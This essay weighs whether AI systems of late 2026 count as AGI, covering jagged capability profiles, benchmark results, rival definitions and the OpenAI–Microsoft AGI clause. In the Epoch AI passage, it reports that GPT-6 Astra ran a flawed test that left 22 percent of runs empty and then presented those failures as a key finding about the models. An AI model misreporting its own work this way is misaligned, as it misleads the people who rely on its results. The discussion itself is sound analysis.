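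According to AI Impacts, "the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman". People have many mental skills, and a machine at least as good as a person at all of them would in practice be much better at some. AI Impacts considered using "human-level" more loosely, for a machine that can compete with people because its superhuman skills make up for the ones it lacks, but thought this was too hard to define.

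The claim is a prediction and doesn't follow from the definition. System Y, the invented AI that did about as well as a typical adult at everything and so estimated odds badly, had no clear deficits but no remarkable strengths either. Real AI is unlikely to be like System Y, because its abilities start from very different levels.

### Three abilities that double every year

Suppose an AI has three abilities, at 4, 1 and 0.25 times human level, and each doubles every year. The weakest reaches human level after two years. By then the other two are at 16 and 4 times human level, so the AI is "human-level" only in its weakest ability.

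If all three abilities grow at the same rate, the strongest stays 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 times as high as the weakest, however fast they grow. Faster growth only makes the last deficit disappear sooner. The ratio changes if the abilities grow at different rates.

| How the abilities grow | Years until the weakest reaches human level | Strongest ability then | Middle ability then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All double every year | 2 | 16 | 4 |
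| The weakest doubles every six months, the others every year | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| The weakest doubles every two years, the others every year | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Only the weakest improves, doubling every year | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In every row the strongest ability ends up at least 4 times as high as a person's. Regardless of the numbers, an AI that already beats people at something will still beat them when its last deficit closes, unless it loses that strength first.

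The claim that the AI would be *far* above human level does depend on them, and it needs a scale on which "4 times human level" means something. Such a scale exists for typing speed but not for tact. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, rates each system by its odds of beating an older one called π0. If "4 times human level" meant four-to-one odds of beating a person, the AI would win 80 percent of the time. "16 times human level" would then mean winning 94 percent of the time, which sounds much less dramatic.

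Many everyday abilities also have a ceiling. Nearly every adult can follow a simple story or recognise a cat almost perfectly, so an AI couldn't be 16 times better at either. An AI without deficits would probably only match people on tasks like these, which are the ones Chollet's criterion is about. It could be far better at tasks such as proving theorems or writing software, where even the best people have a lot of room for improvement.

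How capable an AI is when its last clear deficit disappears depends on the human baseline. An ordinary lawyer may be four times as good as a typical adult at contract law. An AI with no deficits relative to typical adults therefore need not be a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, even if it far exceeds typical adults at some tasks. If the baseline were the best specialist in every field, an AI without deficits would already be close to superintelligence.

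Growth isn't steady either. On Playground's index, the best robot-control system improved 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On precision tasks, it made no measurable progress in that year, and then its odds rose 21-fold. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but half a year later they won more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty. If the last deficit closes in a similar spurt, the other abilities will have had less time to pull ahead. This makes it hard to predict how far above human level they will be.

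### Why profiles are jagged

An AI has a jagged profile if it is far above human level in some abilities and below it in others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which using AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

The oldest explanation is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines often do well at tasks that people find hard and badly at tasks that people find easy. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out objects in pictures until the 2010s.

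Moravec's explanation was that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people are still clumsy at it. On this account, the starting points in the example above were far too close together. By the time computers could pick out the cats, they could do arithmetic billions of times faster than any person.

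The paradox doesn't explain every gap. Evolution never trained people to judge whether a research result is worth publishing, yet experts do this better than AI. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI improves where developers have plenty of training data and good tests, and stalls where they don't. People post their conclusions online but little of the thinking behind them, such as how they realised that an approach wasn't working.

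In their main example, they asked leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write a small web application for practising three chess endgames in which White can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of code for a board with draggable pieces, but they couldn't do the whole task reliably, most often because they chose impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would make sure the endgames worked. The model had even loaded a chess library that could have tested the positions.

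A shortage of data doesn't fully predict which abilities lag. Mineault and colleagues include social reasoning among the abilities AI developers have rarely explored. But *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the capabilities of several AI systems and found social cognition among the strongest, along with language and memory for facts. The weakest included action planning and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Babies acquire object permanence in their first year, so this result fits Moravec's paradox better than it fits a shortage of data.

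Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a task has n steps and an AI gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. At 99 percent per step, it would complete 37 percent of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. People do better than this formula implies, probably because they notice mistakes and recover from them.

Mineault and colleagues tried to measure how much better people do than models on long tasks. They divided the length of task completed 80 percent of the time by the length completed half the time. The p^n formula implies a ratio of about 0.3. Models since GPT-4 have had a ratio of about 0.2, and people have one of 0.04, so people's success falls much more gradually as tasks get longer.

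Assuming failures follow a Weibull distribution, a standard failure curve, these ratios imply that a person who completes half the tasks of a given length would complete about 21 percent of tasks ten times as long. A recent model that also starts at half would complete about 3 percent. Newer models have compensated for this steeper decline by making fewer errors per step. Anthropic's Mythos can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, while GPT-4 could do so only for four-minute tasks.

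AI companies also train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need a quick and reliable way to recognise success. Software tests and proof checkers do this for programming and mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a chart is elegant or a research question is worth asking. This probably explains much of the "growing chasm" that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

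A model's mix of strengths and weaknesses is therefore partly its developer's choice. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as a fixed budget that developers spread over many abilities. Concentrating the budget on one ability can hold back the others, unless they have enough in common that progress carries over. A company that wanted to remove deficits could put more of the budget into its model's weakest abilities. The model would have a smaller lead over humans in its strongest abilities by the time it reached human level in the rest. But customers pay for strengths too, so companies have little reason to stop improving them.

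### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

The strongest models are far better at mathematics than ordinary people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-open problems. A typical adult would solve none of the FrontierMath problems. Astra also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games when it ran in OpenAI's harness. It did less well at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 test, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

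An AI can be the best at one technical skill but not at a closely related one. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks and has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but rated it as bad at software engineering.

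AI still falls short of professionals at much ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

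A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer and older models. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

This result makes AI look less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove tasks once AI has mastered them, most of the remaining tasks will be ones it fails. Most adults would also fail to meet the standard for Epoch's employees, so the failures are deficits relative to professionals but not necessarily relative to ordinary people.

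AI agents show a similar weakness in research projects that last for days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each one. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded its two papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In both projects, the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research. It also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

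Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agent also used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models. But newer models still have trouble judging their own work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors in it. However, the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but found none of them on its own. Mollick was not always sure whether to blame the AI, the instructions or a difference in taste.

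AI's clearest deficits relative to ordinary people are in physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could carry over only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart.

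The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Almost anyone can load a washing machine with their own hands, but the results include no human baseline, and a person steering the same robot, with its three-fingered hands, might also have trouble with the laundry.

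Controlling a robot can also expose failures of understanding that a written test would miss. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of a situation, but they often misread it when they controlled a simulated robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the failure rates aren't realistic accident rates. The results do suggest that an ability can be strong in text and weak elsewhere, which makes an AI's abilities more uneven than written tests indicate.

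If household chores are the last deficit, the AI that masters them will already be better than nearly everyone at mathematics. Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, but the same would be true if the last deficit were in research judgment.

### Whether anyone could date the last deficit

One objection is that there may never be an identifiable moment when the last deficit disappears. There is no obvious reason for AI to overtake people at designing chipmaking machines, repairing equipment in the field and proving theorems at around the same time. Different companies' models also have different weaknesses, so for every task there might be some AI that can do it before any single AI can do them all.

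Suppose an AI has 1,000 deficits, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of disappearing in any given year. About 99 percent would be gone after six and a half years, but the last one would take almost eleven years on average to disappear. For the final four years or so, people would be arguing about ten deficits or fewer, probably obscure ones. They could easily miss one and announce AGI too early, or discover a new one and have to withdraw the announcement.

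This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say when AGI arrived. It is much less of a problem for the claim that an AI without deficits would be superhuman in other ways, because an AI with three obscure deficits would have nearly the same strengths as an AI with none. And if the last deficit takes a long time to close, the other abilities will have longer to improve, as in the row of the table where the strongest one reaches 64 times human level.

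### Effects before and after the last deficit

The moment may also matter less than people expect. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI could come true before any AI is technically human-level. Critics of the human-level threshold go further and say that people should instead watch for particular abilities that would have large effects, such as the ability to speed up AI research, transform the economy or seize power from people. None of these obviously requires an AI to match people at everything. Whether an AI deserves moral consideration is a separate question, since people extend it to animals that would fail almost every test in this debate.

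An AI can also make up for a weakness with a strength. The first chess computers to beat the best players were probably worse at judging positions, but they could search through far more moves. Later, programs that beat the best human players at Go had a blind spot that amateurs could exploit once they knew about it. A person with that blind spot would be unlikely to become a champion, but the programs were still superhuman in normal games. So a deficit is reassuring only if the missing ability is necessary for the harm people fear. An AI that can't load a washing machine may still be able to carry out a cyberattack.

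Other effects could come long after the last deficit disappears. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. For example, AI may soon speed up the discovery of new drugs, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. A more capable AI could help design faster trials, but someone would still have to change the rules.

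Both points make the date when the last deficit disappears less important for society as a whole, but it can matter a great deal within a single line of work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and an AI can do 95 percent of the work almost instantly. The remaining 5 percent still takes people five days, so the project goes at most 20 times faster. That limit disappears only when the AI can do the rest as well. The deficits that matter here are those in that line of work. For example, a laboratory would be held up if its AI couldn't judge which experiment to run next, but not if it couldn't load a dishwasher.

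## What each definition says about the AI systems of 2026

Not everyone defines AGI as the absence of deficits, so people began announcing it long before anyone could say that AI had none left.

### AGI since 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the best language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Later computers far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for many kinds of calculation. Later models would likewise be much better, they wrote, but the key property of generality had "already been achieved".

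Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defended this view again after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman in a narrow domain. He thinks predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of things.

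This definition measures breadth without comparing it to humans, and its pass mark is very low. It fits the original contrast between AGI and narrow AI, but it makes AGI much less important than most people expect. Gubrud, who first used the term, worried about machines that could replace human minds in industry and war, which the models of 2023 could not do. The comparison with ENIAC is also too generous to those models. ENIAC could complete a long calculation correctly given enough time, but a language model of 2023 gave many wrong answers that more time would not have fixed.

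Two other AGI pioneers told Musser that today's AI doesn't qualify. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His objection depends on the missing spark, because a machine that did everything he can do, but faster, would have no deficits relative to him. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, a standard no human meets.

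### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, Nature published a comment article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. (This is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) They concluded that large language models already meet a common definition of AGI, a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

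They spend much of their case rejecting requirements that people don't meet either. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists four: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. Language models make things up, but people also have false memories. Models lack bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

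Chen and colleagues then describe three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that the best models have reached the first two levels and point out that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

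These levels measure strengths, but "almost all cognitive tasks" also rules out many weaknesses. A teenager with an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember last week and plan a birthday party. A machine with uneven abilities might not be able to, so it's reasonable to ask for more evidence from the machine.

In a related comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that a glance is usually enough to recognise real fruit in a grocery shop, but not if many people have been making convincing fakes. He also used the example of a giant table of ready-made answers to argue that behaviour can't settle the question, an objection that would apply even if AI had no deficits.

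Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and colleagues inconsistently define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias towards humans. An alien that communicated only by radio might be intelligent, but it wouldn't be AGI by their definition if it couldn't do tasks that involve moving. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Their best arguments support the modest claim that language models have a form of general intelligence. The claim that these models match people on almost every task is stronger and needs a survey of tasks to support it.

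Two of Chen and colleagues' replies to critics also depend on which definition the reader accepts. Some critics object that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. This is true of skill, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. Other critics object that models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi only answered questions and would still count as intelligent. But the Oracle would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

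### Brockman and Huang on Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people might later decide AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

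He was just as careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was mainly predicting how people will use the word, and the prediction could come true even if not everyone agrees on what Astra can do.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* According to TechSpot (2026), he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw at the time. The two announcements are hard to reconcile unless he changed his definition in between. The AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

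A definition can also make it easy to claim that AGI has arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts systems that work "within a specific domain under close supervision" as a first stage of AGI. Most writers would call a system limited to one domain narrow AI.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Walsh was in effect applying the deficit-based definition.

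### Todd's list, checked against later models

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argued in April 2026 that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but still worse than almost all humans at others, and he listed some candidates for the latter. The models he had in mind, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are now several releases old, so the next table compares the main items on his list with later evidence.

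| Weakness in April 2026 | Later evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as having a bathroom decorated | A research agent failed at six-day projects; an AI-run shop lost money | Probably |
| Simple web navigation | Astra fills in forms and moves between web pages, often faster than people | Probably not |
| Playing Pokémon as well as a child | Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are much shorter | Doubtful |
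| Dealing with people who are trying to cheat it | No direct comparison with ordinary people | Unclear |
| Learning from more than about a week of experience | Models can keep notes, but don't learn as people do | Yes, unless notes count |
| Knowing how confident to be | Few good tests exist | Unclear |
| Making a sandwich | Language models controlling a robot couldn't load a washing machine | Yes |

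An AI ran a shop in San Francisco on its own. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that the AI fell behind on the rent and carelessly approved staff leave, and that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. This suggests a deficit relative to humans, but many people also lose money on a new shop. To show a deficit, someone would have to give ordinary adults the same shop, budget and suppliers and compare the results.

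Huxiu also reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for just 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. This steep drop alone is not evidence of a deficit, because people may show a steeper one. Astra's shorter time is about 10 percent of its longer one, and Mineault and colleagues estimated that the same ratio for people is only 4 percent. By that estimate, a person who succeeded at half of all 12-hour tasks would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about half an hour. The two ratios may come from different kinds of task, however.

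Memory is the clearest case where whether an AI qualifies as AGI depends on what counts as part of the system. Brockman told Stratechery that whether an AI stores memories inside the model or in a written "scratchpad" is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues would give no credit for feeding old records back into a model. A practical test would be to give an AI a new job for a month, let it keep any notes, and see whether it improves as much as a new employee would.

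Todd responds to the argument that AI already has the raw intelligence for AGI and only lacks the right software around it. He thinks some of the gaps are in the model's own skills, and adds that if nobody has built the necessary software, AGI doesn't exist yet. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own harness, which shows that software can sometimes remove most of a gap. But OpenAI had already built that harness, and a definition of AGI should apply only to systems that people have built.

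### Ten tasks and a list of old tests

Gary Marcus at first called Astra "pretty impressive" and said that several reports suggested a genuine advance, according to a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He was also pleased that it built explicit symbolic models, an approach he had campaigned for. But when Huang declared that AGI had been achieved, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so (Fortune, 2026) and referred back to ten tasks from a bet.

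In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage published the terms of the bet in December 2024. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects AI to manage at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, he will give $20,000 to charity, and if it does, Marcus will give $2,000. They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require experts, and four test the limits of the most proficient people. In their order, the tasks are:

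- following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

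Only six tasks are outside the last group, so an AI needs at least two from that group to reach eight. Hardly any human could complete two of them. Marcus and Brundage call eight out of ten "strong evidence" of generality, which is reasonable, but an AI could fall short and still be as general as a person. The tasks are therefore useful for answering someone who says AGI has been proved, but a score below eight is weak evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

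AI has made clear progress on at least two of the tasks. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the human baseline. It also helped with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra converted it into a checkable form and verified it. To pass the proof task, the judges would want an AI to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges have until after the end of 2027 to decide, and they can take months.

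The AGI Society also used the Navier–Stokes proof to point out that abilities shown by several of a company's AI systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have found it. The bet's rules address this by barring ten completely separate systems, though they allow some tailoring to each task.

The society assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. These include the coffee, university and employment tests, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain from its design. The society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace and Turing tests. It found that nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

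Even where Astra has a benchmark score, the score may not show whether it has a deficit relative to humans. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Without a human baseline, these seemingly low scores don't show whether people would do better.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest AI systems of late 2026. "Undecided" means the evidence needed for a verdict is missing.

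| Standard | Verdict | Main evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of tasks at any level (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | AGI since about 2023 | Language models can attempt an open-ended range of tasks |
| Conversation and expert performance (Chen and colleagues) | AGI | Expert results in several fields; weaknesses count for little |
| No clear deficit relative to ordinary people, including physical tasks | Not AGI | Household chores, though nobody has compared people using the same robot |
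| No clear deficit relative to ordinary people, mental tasks only | Undecided | Long projects and lasting memory are likely gaps; human baselines are missing |
| Learning as efficiently as people (Chollet) | Undecided | Astra needs fewer moves in new games but costs more; its prior training is unknown |
| Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI) | Undecided | The last official rating, "Emerging", came before Astra |
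| Full marks in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not AGI | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100; a score for Astra is missing |
| At least the human median on ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Undecided | Good tests of several faculties are missing |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not AGI | AI fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks; a test across the whole economy is missing |
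| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided | The judges have not ruled |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict possible | The scale has no point at which AGI begins |

The AI systems of 2026 clearly meet two of the definitions, both of which are based on what AI can do and mostly ignore what it can't. They clearly fail one, which includes physical work, a requirement many definitions leave out. For most of the others, nobody has done the testing needed to decide, so confident announcements either way are premature.

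### Disagreements about facts and about words

If Agüera y Arcas and Todd adopted the same definition of AGI, they would have little left to argue about. Both think that language models are far broader than earlier AI, and Todd accepts that calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI could help to highlight that breadth. But he thinks the name will confuse people, because most of them use the term for something stronger.

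Walsh and Brockman may have a factual disagreement. Anyone with access to Astra can test whether an eight-year-old can do something trivial that it can't. If physical tasks count, Walsh is already right, because an eight-year-old can do household chores that Astra can't. If they don't count, he still has to produce an example. Whether AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work is also a factual question, once someone has specified the people, the work and the prices.

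Maudlin's dispute with Chen and colleagues is different because no new benchmark result would resolve it. They disagree about whether intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Their disagreement goes beyond the meaning of "AGI" because it affects what people should conclude about a machine's mind, but it has little bearing on which jobs the machine can do.

People can agree on what an AI system can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, just as astronomers knew Pluto's size and orbit while they argued about whether to call it a planet. Huxiu argues that the disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, since the arguments would stop if it had. But as long as "AGI" has several meanings, some people will deny that it exists however capable AI becomes.

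A vague definition doesn't support a denial either. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She raises good questions about the phrase "generally smarter than humans", such as which humans it means. But if nobody can answer them, neither the claim that Astra has achieved AGI nor its denial has a clear meaning.

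### Who gains from each reading

Huang had obvious reasons to welcome AGI. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and he promised in his post that another 400,000 were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) also reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe built the OpenAI data centre, "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web points out that none of this makes Huang's claim false.

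OpenAI also stands to gain, although its leaders have used the word differently. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with that description but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money. The company was then preparing to go public. Yet on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution" and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

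People who say AGI hasn't arrived can have motives too. Marcus has a bet and a long record of scepticism to defend. Todd says he worries that if people think AGI is already here and life looks much the same, they will stop taking warnings about it seriously. He expects true AGI to change the world far more than current AI has.

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

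OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms several times. The $100 billion profit standard, reportedly part of their 2023 agreement, protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI based on a benchmark. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. As late as February 2026, both companies said the definition and the process were unchanged.

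Two months later the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this wording to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed at Astra's launch that AGI no longer had anything to do with the agreement. According to Huxiu, he called AGI more of a mission or spiritual concept.

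Brockman could therefore speak of an "AGI era" without any loss to Microsoft and without having to convince a panel. The change made such statements easier to make and less informative. A declaration under the 2025 terms would have forced independent experts to choose a standard and publish a verdict, or to explain why they couldn't.

### Replacing the word

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that the term was useful only while AI was far from it. When all AI was narrow, it didn't matter that people meant slightly different things by the term. Today's systems have passed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has similarly compared the approach to AGI with driving towards a region that has vague boundaries. "Head for the mountains" is a good instruction from 300 miles away, but it won't help two drivers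 who are already in the foothills agree on where to meet.

Toner thinks people mostly use "AGI" for two purposes. Some want to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve, and they can say that directly or talk about superintelligence. Others want to say that a certain advance will change everything, and she asks them to name the advance. It could be AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do and so causes lasting job losses, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration. These advances could arrive years apart, in any order.

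The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has named several milestones of this kind. As Todd describes them, they include:

- an Automated Coder, which can replace all the software engineers on an AGI project
- a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can fully automate AI research and development
- a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
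- an Artificial Superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional

The first two are clearly better because they specify the work and the people to be replaced. An AI company could check whether it still benefits from its human programmers. The third again requires a list of "virtually all cognitive tasks", and the fourth also needs a scale on which one lead can be twice as large as another. More precise names don't help much if their definitions still contain the same vague phrases.

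Toner also notes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's objection that phrases like "cognitive tasks" make people lose interest. For readers who expect radical change, Toner suggests vivid milestones such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. That would be easy to recognise, but it would come long after the decisions that people need a warning about, so it can't replace milestones based on what AI can do.

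*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors, argues that researchers should drop AGI as a shared goal, whatever they call it. According to the paper, the goal creates an illusion of consensus and hides value judgements about which abilities matter. It proposes that researchers instead pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

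Defining AGI does involve value judgements, as the arguments over physical work and economic value show. But if we focus only on specific goals, we can miss what happens when one system combines many abilities. Todd argues that an AI narrower than a person remains a tool, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. People who study that possibility need a term for it. Its critics need one too, because OpenAI's charter still makes AGI the centre of the company's mission.
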